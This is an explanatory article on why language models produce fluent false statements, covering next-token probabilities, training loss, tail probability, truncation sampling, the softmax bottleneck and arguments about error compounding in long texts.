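# Rare errors and confident falsehoods in text generators: where they come from and how far training and decoding can reduce them

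## How a text generator produces statements, and the argument that it must sometimes be wrong

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. Most of what they write is fluent and much of it is right, but they sometimes produce a statement that reads well and is false. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. This definition follows OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers.

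People explain these errors in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is that the program picks words at random, so sooner or later it must pick a bad one. The other is that the probabilities themselves are wrong, so a false answer was likely before the program picked anything. The difference matters in practice because a remedy for unlucky picks does little against a false answer that already has most of the probability.

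In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They tried three times through DeepSeek's app in May 2025 and got "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three answers were wrong, because the birthday of Kalai, the paper's first author, is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

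The models in these examples are old, but later models still hallucinate. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a more recent test with questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. Newer models have come out since that test.

### From scores to sentences

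Before a model can do anything with a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns them into probabilities:

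probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The result is the next-token distribution: a list that gives every possible next token a probability, with the whole list adding up to 1.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and is given the opening words "Her birthday is in". It computes a logit of 3 for "June", 1 for "July", 0 for "May" and −5 for "cheese". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 0.007, and their sum is about 23.8. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 84.4% for "June", 11.4% for "July", 4.2% for "May" and 0.03% for "cheese". No finite logit can make a token's probability zero, because the exponential of any number is positive. Much of the argument below depends on this property.

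According to Aboulalaâ, the program computes a whole distribution, even though it needs only one word, because several continuations are usually right. After "The story begins with", hundreds of words are acceptable, and a rule that allowed only one would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given everything before it:

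P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after the birthday prompt a model gives the token "15" a probability of 5%, then a hyphen 99%, then "06" 10%. By the chain rule, the probability of the answer "15-06" is the product of these, 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.10, or about half a percent. The model computes one next-token distribution at a time. It could not store a probability for every possible text, because a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens allows around 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ calculates.

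Decoding is the rule for choosing a token from the distribution, and its simplest form is sampling. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length 1 cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. A dart thrown at a random point on the line selects the token whose piece it hits. The generator adds that token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next throw. In the toy example, the dart lands on "June" about five times in six and on "cheese" about once in 3,500 throws. Two runs from the same prompt can differ because the darts land in different places, which is how one model could give three dates for one birthday. Deployed chatbots usually alter the distribution before sampling from it, either by sharpening it (with a setting called temperature) or by cutting off the least likely tokens (truncation).

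### What training rewards

The logits come from a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program goes through the training text and adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average, over all positions in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The negative logarithm is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, about 0.7 when it is 50%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. A model therefore lowers its loss by giving high probability to what people wrote.

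It is easy to work out where this leads. Suppose 100 passages in the training text open with the same words, and 70 of them continue with token A and 30 with token B. If the model gives A the probability q and B the remainder, its average loss on these passages is

−0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

and this is smallest when q equals 0.7. The best the model can do is to reproduce the proportions in the text. It makes no difference to the calculation whether A or B is true. One could swap the truth of the two and every number would stay where it is.

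OpenAI points out that nobody labels the sentences in the training text as true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, says more bluntly that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true."

That is correct about the loss, but a model trained to imitate text will still often produce true statements. Where many texts agree and are right, as they do about the capital of France, the true continuation is also the common one, so a model that copies proportions will mostly get it right. The network may also represent truth internally, even though no term in the loss rewards it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activity carried signals that predicted whether its answers were accurate. The opinion piece therefore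 goes too far when it adds that there is little reason to connect a model's outputs to any internal representation.

After pretraining, developers adjust the model towards answers that earn a high reward from people or from other programs, a stage they call post-training. The reward can depend on whether an answer is true. Aboulalaâ stresses that the outcome is still a probability distribution over texts, with different weights. A chatbot samples from it in the same way.

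### The outlier argument

From these parts people build an argument that any such system must sometimes be wrong. It runs like this:

1. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible continuation of a text has some probability.
2. Some of those continuations are false statements.
3. The program draws its continuations at random, and its users make it draw an enormous number of times.
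4. So, given enough draws, it will produce a false statement.

If each answer has the same chance p of containing a false statement, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one false statement in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in ten thousand, this chance is 63% after ten thousand answers and 99.995% after a hundred thousand. For any p above zero, the chance approaches 100% as n grows.

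Aboulalaâ gives a version of this argument for single tokens. At a given step, many thousands of tokens each get a tiny probability, and these may add up to a few percent, say 3%. If a model samples 500 tokens from the unaltered distribution, the chance that it never picks one of these unlikely tokens is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or roughly one in four million, so the text almost certainly contains at least one. But the 3% is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01%, the chance of an unlikely token in 500 draws drops to about 5%.

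The argument is sound for a fixed prompt and unaltered sampling, but it is weaker than it looks because its first premise requires only that the probability of a false continuation be above zero, however small. If a certain falsehood had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ per answer, a service that gave a billion answers a day would take, on average, far longer than the age of the universe to produce it once. It would still be true that the service must sometimes be wrong, but this would have no practical importance.

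The argument that a model will certainly make an error eventually also assumes that the chance of error stays the same from one answer to the next. Suppose a developer kept improving a model, so that the chance of a false statement was 1/4 in the first answer, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. These chances add up to 1/2, and the probability that the model ever produced a falsehood couldn't exceed that sum, however long it ran. No real developer has managed anything like this, but the example shows that an error can be possible in every answer without being certain to happen eventually.

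The first premise, that every false statement has a nonzero probability, depends on the softmax, and a developer can override it. Truncation, for example, sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Kalai and colleagues mention two models that never err, one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that only repeats passages from an error-free collection of texts. Neither is much use, but both give every false statement a probability of zero, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

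### Unlikely tokens and rare facts

Producing an unlikely token is also different from making a false statement. A generator may pick an unusual adjective and do no harm, and a false statement may consist entirely of likely tokens. Discussions of hallucination tend to obscure this difference because they use the word "tail" for two things.

The low-probability tail of the model's output consists of the many tokens that each get a tiny probability at a given step, such as "cheese" in the toy example. This is different from the long list of rare facts, which appear seldom or never in the training data. OpenAI illustrates the problem with rare facts by contrasting spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so a model with enough data and capacity stops making spelling mistakes. But a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen it in training can't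 work it out from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate on such facts to the share of them that appear only once in the training data, called the singleton rate.

Rare facts and unlikely tokens can occur separately. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is very common, and a model that writes "Lyon" instead has very probably drawn from the low-probability tail. Kalai's birthday is presumably a rare fact, yet "15-06" contains no unusual token, since a day and a month are what one would expect after a request for a date in that format. Cutting off unlikely tokens might well prevent "Lyon", but it is hard to see how it would supply the birthday.

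### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confident" causes similar trouble, since it can describe a probability, a pattern of repeated answers or a manner of speaking.

A model is confident in the probabilistic sense when it assigns an answer a high probability. Aboulalaâ warns that a probability of 0.7 for a token estimates how often that token follows such words, and shouldn't be read as a degree of belief in what the sentence claims. Calibration, as statisticians use the term, is a separate property: how closely such probabilities match the rate at which answers are right.

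Confidence in the sense of agreement is measured by asking the same question several times, say ten, and counting how many answers match. If the program samples from the unaltered distribution, agreement is an estimate of the answer's probability. Other decoding methods can make agreement and probability differ. A program that always takes the most likely token will give the same answer every time, even when that answer has a probability of only 2% and its nearest rival has 1.9%.

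In the third sense confidence is a matter of wording. The sentence simply asserts something, with no "probably" and no "I'm not sure".

By these measures the birthday answers are less confident than they appear. Three tries gave three different dates, so it is unlikely that any one date had a high probability. The answers sounded assured partly because the prompt asked for a bare date, which left the model to choose between a date and a refusal. In another test by Kalai and colleagues, the wrong answers were more consistent. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again only if it knew, and in ten separate trials it answered "2" or "3", when the right answer is 1.

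A reader who asks once sees only the wording of one answer, not the probabilities or the other answers the model might have given. Wording is a poor guide to accuracy. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes research by communication scientists, who found that users rate an eloquent AI system that gives incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers. The two systems differed in both style and accuracy, so the equal ratings mean that eloquence made up for the errors.

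Other experiments point to the same conclusion. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Aalborg University describes a much smaller experiment, with 24 participants, on the effect of confident wording. Confident answers generally raised trust, although some participants grew suspicious when the chatbot was very assertive and couldn't back up what it said.

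The cross-entropy loss trains a model to produce the kind of sentence people write, and it does this equally for true and false sentences. The model's false statements are therefore fluent too, and a reader who takes fluency as a sign of care or knowledge, as one reasonably might with a human writer, will miss many of the errors.

### Where the outlier argument stops

Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 had given Kalai's true birthday a probability of 95%, and that the wrong dates were unlucky samples. The chance of three wrong dates in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If the true date had a probability of 50%, the chance would be one in eight, so three tries can't rule out a probability that high. Those three tries were also chosen for publication because they make a point. The letter-counting test is harder to put down to luck. If the right count had a probability of even 50%, ten wrong answers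 in ten trials would occur in about one in a thousand such tests.

The decoding settings make an unlucky draw even less likely. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek's web interface uses a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens rarer than they are in the model's own distribution. It is uncertain whether the app had the same setting in May 2025, but if it did, the unlikely draws that the outlier argument relies on were rarer than usual in the birthday test.

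The number of ways to be wrong better explains the birthday answers. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Each wrong date has a probability under 0.3%, but together they add up to 99.7%. If the model's distribution looked anything like this, a wrong date was the normal result of sampling, not an outlier. Always taking the most likely token would not have helped. It would have given the same date every time, very likely a wrong one, unless the most likely reply was a refusal.

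The outlier argument explains an occasional "Lyon", but it has no premise about how much probability false answers receive, and both DeepSeek examples depend on that amount. Kalai and colleagues also reject the related idea that the fault lies in writing one word at a time. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-token distributions. They therefore argue that, statistically and setting aside limits on computation, writing word by word is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word after another. They trace the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and argue that a model would make them even if its training text contained no mistakes.

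## Why models give too much probability to wrong words

The outlier argument doesn't establish how much total probability the wrong words have. A trained model tends to give them more than they have in human writing, partly because of the training loss and partly because of the network's architecture.

The softmax can give wrong words probabilities very close to zero, so it doesn't by itself explain why models give them too much. A token whose logit is 28 below the top token's has a probability more than a trillion times smaller, and fifty thousand such tokens would together get less than one ten-millionth of the total probability. An explanation also has to cover why training leaves wrong words with much more than that.

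### How the loss treats right and wrong words

The cross-entropy loss at a single position is −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If q is one in a million, the loss is 13.8. If q is one in a trillion, it is 27.6, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. Probability given to wrong tokens raises the loss only by leaving less for the right one, and the effect is small. If a model lowers the right token's probability from 100% to 95% and gives the other 5% to wrong tokens, the loss at that position rises from 0 to about 0.05. Doing this at about 270 positions adds as much loss as giving one right token a probability of one in a million.

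Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the same asymmetry with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all words x of P\*(x) × log(P\*(x) ÷ P(x))

P is the model's distribution, and P\* is the "true" one, the proportions in which words follow this context in human writing. Minimising cross-entropy also minimises D, because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model. A word that never occurs in this context has P\*(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

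Suppose words A and B each follow a certain phrase half the time and C never does. One model gives A and B 48% each and C 4%, so one draw in 25 is wrong. Its divergence is about 0.04. Another model gives B a probability of one in a million and A the rest. It never writes a wrong word, but its divergence is 6.2, about 150 times as large. Statisticians call this divergence mode-covering, because a model does well on it only by covering everything that occurs. Swapping P and P\* in the formula would reverse the ranking. The model that sometimes writes C would then have an infinite divergence, and the one that nearly always writes A would have a divergence of about 0.7.

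Training updates follow the same pattern. At each position, an update pushes the logit of every absent token down with a force equal to its current probability, and pushes the logit of the token that occurred up with a force of 1 minus its probability. A wrong word with a probability of one in a million therefore gets a downward push of one millionth at each position where it is absent. If it occurs once, it gets an upward push of almost 1, about as large as the downward pushes from a million such positions combined.

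None of this by itself makes the total too large. Suppose that in some context 99% of continuations are words the model has learned to expect, and 1% are other words that follow no pattern it has learned. The loss is then smallest when the model gives the other words exactly 1% in total, for the same reason that 70% was the best value in the earlier example of tokens A and B. But the model must spread that 1% over every word it can't rule out. If it spreads it evenly over 50,000 words and only 500 of them ever occur in that context, 99% of that 1% goes to words that never occur there. Learning which 500 are possible would lower the average loss in that context by about 0.046, so training rewards it only slightly.

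It is hard for a model to learn which word sequences are wrong and which are merely rare, because people constantly write things nobody has written before. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, give the example of a sentence about a park pond filled with Diet Coke, which is new but good English. They also counted word sequences in a collection of web text and found that, for sequences of three words or more, the next one still had a considerable chance of being new after ten million samples. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes that when a few items are common and very many are rare, the share of probability belonging to items seen exactly once shrinks slowly as the data grow, because there are always more rare items to find. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers often go through the training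 text only once, so each step uses text that is new to the model. They describe the probability a model keeps for unexpected words as a hedge.

### The unreliable tail

The best-known evidence that this hedge causes trouble is in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, tiny by present standards, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents by sampling from its unaltered distribution. The continuations often drifted into nonsense. One passage about stranded whales described a migration of the "umidauda", an animal that doesn't exist.

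"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" blames wrong words on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together get too much. Its main measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. If GPT-2's distribution matched human writing, text sampled from it should have about the same perplexity as text by people. But the human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and the samples 22.73. The samples also used rare words slightly more often than people do.

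This is good evidence that the model's distribution differs from the human one, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from the tail at any single step. Perplexity is averaged over a whole passage, and Holtzman and colleagues say that the model has difficulty recovering after an unlikely token, so later tokens also raise the perplexity. When they used nucleus sampling, which removes roughly the least likely 5% of the probability at each step, perplexity fell to 13.13, close to the human figure. That fits their explanation, although removing unlikely tokens would lower the perplexity of samples from any model, even a perfect one.

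In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) also suspect that models capture the tails poorly, but they offer this as one of several possible explanations for incoherent samples.

### The smoothing model and the 5% example

Hewitt and colleagues turn the idea of a hedge into a formula. They treat the learned distribution as a mixture:

P(x) = λ × P\*(x) + (1 − λ) × Q(x)

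Q is a smoothing distribution that gives every word in the vocabulary nearly the same probability, and λ is a number close to 1 that can vary with the context. Older language models counted short word sequences, and their developers added smoothing so that sequences missing from the counts would not get a probability of zero. The proposal is that training a neural network produces something similar without anyone adding it.

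With λ = 0.95 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token gets 0.05 ÷ 50,000, or one in a million, from the smoothing. Now suppose that only 100 tokens make sense at a given step. The other 49,900 have one in a million each, and

49,900 × 0.000001 = 0.0499

or about 5%, so about one draw in twenty lands on one of them.

To see what such a mixture does to text, Hewitt and colleagues built a model that counts which words follow each four-word phrase. Without smoothing, it wrote locally coherent text about the controller of a small drone. With uniform smoothing, it produced a passable medical phrase and then a string of unrelated words and fragments. The demonstration is deliberately extreme, because a counting model has no information about what follows a phrase it hasn't seen, whereas a neural network can apply what it has learned about "house" to a sentence with "home".

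The 5% depends on the numbers assumed. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) notes that Meta's went from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3. With 100 sensible tokens and a probability of one in a million for each of the rest, the total probability of the rest would rise from 3.2% to 12.8%. But there is no reason to expect the probability per token to stay at one in a million. If the smoothing has a fixed total share, as in the formula, a larger vocabulary divides that share into smaller pieces.

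Probabilities in real tails also fall with rank. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) reports that, on Wikipedia articles, the top few tokens usually had at least 1% each and the probabilities below them fell roughly as 1 ÷ rank^1.8. On such a curve, the token at rank 200 is about 29% as likely as the token at rank 100. If the sixth token has 1%, all the tokens below rank 100 add up to about 0.8%. Over four fifths of that belongs to ranks 101 to 1,000, and the rest is spread over the tens of thousands of tokens further down.

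*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a higher figure for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. On 2,000 samples from a set of questions and passages, the 100 most likely tokens had about 96% of the probability on average, leaving about 4% for the rest. The paper also puts the total below rank 1,000 at 0.031%, but it counts an average of 3,247 tokens with a probability above one in 100,000, and the ones below rank 1,000 would together have more than 2%. Because of this contradiction, its numbers are a rough guide at best.

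All these totals include unlikely tokens that are acceptable. Tables in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) show that after "My name is", GPT-2 gives "David" a probability of 1.1% and "Avery" 0.013%. "Avery" ranks 1,170th but is still an acceptable continuation. So a tail of 4% doesn't mean that 4% of draws are wrong, and neither Gemma's figures nor the Wikipedia measurements distinguish acceptable tokens from errors.

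The same tables are evidence against the assumption that smoothing is nearly uniform. Given the capitals of three other countries and then "The capital of Ghana is", GPT-2 gives 99% to "Acc", the start of "Accra". It gives 0.68% to "Ab" and 0.067% to "Kum", which look like the beginnings of "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, and "Kumasi", Ghana's second city. If smoothing took 20% of the probability and spread it evenly over 50,000 tokens, each would get 0.0004%. The "Ab" token has about 1,700 times as much. Uniform smoothing can't explain why near misses like these get so much probability. Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture an idealised assumption, and it is better at explaining why stray tokens appear at all than which ones appear.

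### A small layer and a large vocabulary

Another cause is the last layer of the network. A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, then multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to get one logit per token. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state has only 1,600 numbers for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and the model can't produce some distributions whatever the hidden state is. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

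The log-probabilities for many contexts form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each context. The grid's rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. A model whose hidden state has d numbers can only produce a grid of rank d + 1 or less. If the grid for human language has a much higher rank, the model can only approximate it. Yang and colleagues, who described the bottleneck in 2018, conjectured that the rank for human language is much higher, but nobody can compute the true grid to check.

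Finlayson and colleagues show the effect with a toy model that has three tokens, with weights of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and a hidden state of a single number h. When h is 2.55, the softmax gives the tokens probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%. At the lowest possible loss, the average weight under the model's distribution must equal the average weight under the true one. A true distribution of 0%, 70% and 30% has the same average weight as the model's, about 0.58. If that is the true distribution, the model's loss is lowest when it predicts 33%, 50% and 17%, so even with more training data, about a third of its draws will be the first token, which never occurs.

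Real models use far more than one number, so the effect is much milder. It may explain why GPT-2, given the prompt "Taylor", gives 0.22% probability to the fragment "Sw", more than it gives to the ordinary surname "Hanson". GPT-2 gives 43% to "Swift", and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" has similar weights to "Swift", so a hidden state that raises the probability of one also raises the other.

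From this they derive a threshold above which a token can't be one that never occurs. Write pᵢ for the true probability of token i and qᵢ for the model's. Assume that the model never underestimates a token too badly, so that every qₖ is at least e^(−δ) × pₖ for some number δ. Since both distributions add up to 1, any excess on token i must come from the other tokens:

qᵢ − pᵢ = sum over the other tokens k of (pₖ − qₖ) ≤ (1 − e^(−δ)) × (sum of the other pₖ) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

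A token that never occurs has pᵢ = 0, so the model can give it at most 1 − e^(−δ). A rule that discards every token the model gives that probability or less will therefore never pick a token whose true probability is zero.

In the toy model, Finlayson and colleagues assume that no token's true probability is more than 1.9 times the probability the model gives it. The threshold is then 1 − 1/1.9, or 47%. Only the second token, at 50%, is above it. The rule rightly discards the first token, which never occurs, but also discards the third, which should appear 30% of the time.

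The proof is correct, but its threshold depends on δ, and the bottleneck doesn't determine δ. The only limit on δ that Finlayson and colleagues derive without further assumptions comes from the smallest probability the model outputs. If that is one in a million, the threshold is 99.9999%, which almost no token would pass. In practice, people use thresholds such as 0.09%. The proof covers that threshold only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability, and no one has shown that any model does. The proof explains why cutting off unlikely tokens could work, but it doesn't show that it does for a given model and threshold.

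Finlayson and colleagues take the distribution of internet text as a stand-in for the true distribution, so "true probability" here depends on what people write, even when it is false. If some people on the internet write that the capital of Ghana is Abuja, then "Ab" has a true probability above zero, and a perfect threshold would keep it.

### A test against a known language

No one knows the true probabilities of sentences in a human language, so LeBrun and colleagues made an artificial language to compare a model's probabilities with the right ones. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as the language, which gave every sentence a known probability. They then sampled a million sentences from it, trained new models on them, and compared the new models' probabilities with the known ones on 500,000 further samples.

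The new models gave these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. A shortfall on average is unsurprising, because the expected shortfall in log-probability equals the divergence D, which can't be negative. After about five passes through the training sentences, the medium-sized model estimated their probabilities almost exactly, but it still underestimated those of new sentences. Training on 30 million fresh sentences reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

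To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues repeatedly altered the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting random tokens, up to 30 times each, which produced 15 million sequences. The model's probabilities were about right after a few changes and too high after more. The model also overestimated the probability of most sequences of randomly chosen tokens. They conclude that models spread probability too evenly over possible texts, as one would expect from the smoothing formula.

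The main doubt is whether this holds for human language and for larger models. LeBrun and colleagues say their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. They think this made the task easier, if anything, because the models learning the language were of the same type as the one that generated it. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 Large, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on a modern model.

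*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models of up to 12 billion parameters with the actual proportions of next tokens in their training text. For all but the smallest models, the most common result was an almost perfect match. Most of the best matches were passages such as templates and standard code, which occur many times and always continue the same way. In the worst matches, the context was usually so rare that the counts themselves were a poor estimate. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the rare sentences that LeBrun and colleagues studied.

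In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) found that models consistently gave grammatical sentences with odd meanings a lower probability than ungrammatical sentences, so the ungrammatical ones didn't have a distinctively low probability. This is consistent with the idea that models give malformed text too much probability, but it doesn't test that idea, because no one knows the right probability for either kind of sentence.

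Researchers also disagree about which distributions models learn worst. LeBrun and colleagues found larger errors for languages with fewer likely continuations at each step. Hewitt and colleagues similarly assume that smoothing is weaker where many words are possible, but call this probably the most tenuous part of their model. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, instead conclude that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder to learn accurately. Such distributions take more capacity to store and more training steps to fit. They also need larger embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens), which is similar to the bottleneck. The results may not conflict, since LeBrun and colleagues measured errors on whole sentences while Zucchet and colleagues looked at single next-token distributions, but nobody has reconciled them.

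*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) gives the most direct sign that the tail still matters in a large current model. Dia trained a 33-billion-parameter reasoning model by reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from answers it has generated. Cutting off unlikely tokens while the model generated these answers raised its average test score by 1.9 points when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and by 5.2 points when the limit was 32,000. On competitive programming, the model did worse at the shorter limit and much better at the longer one. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its method changes what the model learns as well as which tokens it picks, so the gains don't measure how much probability the model gave to wrong words.

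## How one wrong word affects the rest of the text

Every token a generator picks stays in the context for all later tokens, so the harm from wrong words depends on both how often they occur and what the model writes after them.

### The length formula

The outlier argument's formula for many answers also applies to the steps of a single text. If every step has the same chance e of going wrong, whatever happened at the other steps, then n steps all go right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one error is

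1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

In the smoothing example, senseless tokens have 5% of the probability at each step. Since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, a text of 100 tokens has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one of them.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, that long answers must drift away from the truth. He defines e as the probability that a token leads out of the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He calls autoregressive models, which write one token after another, "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

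Even a small error rate quickly lowers the chance that a whole text is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance falls to one half after about 70 tokens if the error rate per token, e, is 1%, and after about 700 tokens if it is 0.1%.

One can also read the formula more hopefully. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, when each step goes right with probability p:

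H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a one-half chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. Even if LeCun's assumptions were right, the limit his formula sets on length would therefore depend on how small developers can make e, the error rate per step.

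### What the formula leaves out

Miranda names three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledges the second, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

It is possible to drop independence and keep most of the formula. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token is wrong, e₂ the chance that the second is wrong if the first was right, and so on. By the chain rule,

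P(no error) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

and this holds for any text generator. The product goes to zero if the rates stay above some fixed level, but not if they fall fast enough, as in the earlier example of a model that its developer kept improving. The dispute is really about whether the error rate stays up in texts that have been right so far.

One reason the error rate can fall as an answer gets longer is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and errs at 10% of tokens on the other half. The average rate at the first token is 5%, and the formula, which assumes that rate at every token, predicts that 0.6% of answers will still be correct after 100 tokens. In fact about half will be, because all the errors are in answers to the hard questions.

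Tokens differ too. Articles, word endings and most connecting words assert nothing that could be false. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide the n tokens of a text into k "key" tokens with a high error rate and the rest with a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In one measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If a 100-token text has 9 such tokens, and the error rate is 5% on those and, say, 0.01% on the others, the chance that the whole text is correct is about 62%. With an error rate of 5% on every token, it would be 0.6%.

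That is a large difference, but the decline could still be exponential. To conclude otherwise, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, perhaps up to a fixed maximum. But the 9% they cite is a share of all tokens. If that share holds at every length, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, and its chance of being correct is again below 1%. Tokens that depend on distant context also aren't the same as tokens that carry factual claims. The "15" in a wrong birthday depends on knowledge of the person, and there may be no distant context at all. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis and acknowledge that they haven't fitted it to data.

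A harmless slip, such as an odd adjective, usually leaves an answer in LeCun's set of correct answers, so it doesn't count towards e. The 5% in the smoothing example isn't an estimate of e, because it counts every senseless token, even a stray word fragment that a reader would take for a typing error.

Recovery changes the formula more than any of this. Miranda proposes comparing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose a text on track goes off with probability e at each step, and a text off track returns with probability r. In the long run, departures and returns balance, and the share of time on track is

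r ÷ (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, a text is on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. Miranda reports no measurements and is considering systems with an outside checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof.

A text that makes a mistake and then corrects it counts as correct if only the final answer matters, but not if every sentence has to be true. In a discussion under the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter calls LeCun "trivially wrong", because a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replies that if the model's distribution differs at all from that of human text, long samples still become exponentially less likely to occur in human writing, and the model has to continue texts unlike any it was trained on.

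The second commenter's mathematics is correct, but it applies to any lasting difference, including a slight preference for "however" over "but". The post's author makes roughly the same point in reply, saying that a text can make sense even if it is very unlikely to have come from the original writers.

In the interview, LeCun also gives a reason for error that doesn't depend on the formula. He says developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining prompts are too varied for training to cover. This argument is about unusual questions, so it would apply to short answers as much as to long ones.

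### Accuracy can also fall faster than the formula predicts

Dependence between errors can reduce accuracy, although critics of LeCun tend to treat it as good news. If errors were independent, the logarithm of a model's accuracy would fall in a straight line as the task got longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell faster than that on repetitive tasks with one right output. The steep drop typically began at a length between 10 and 300, so the models were far from reaching their input limit of roughly 100,000 tokens.

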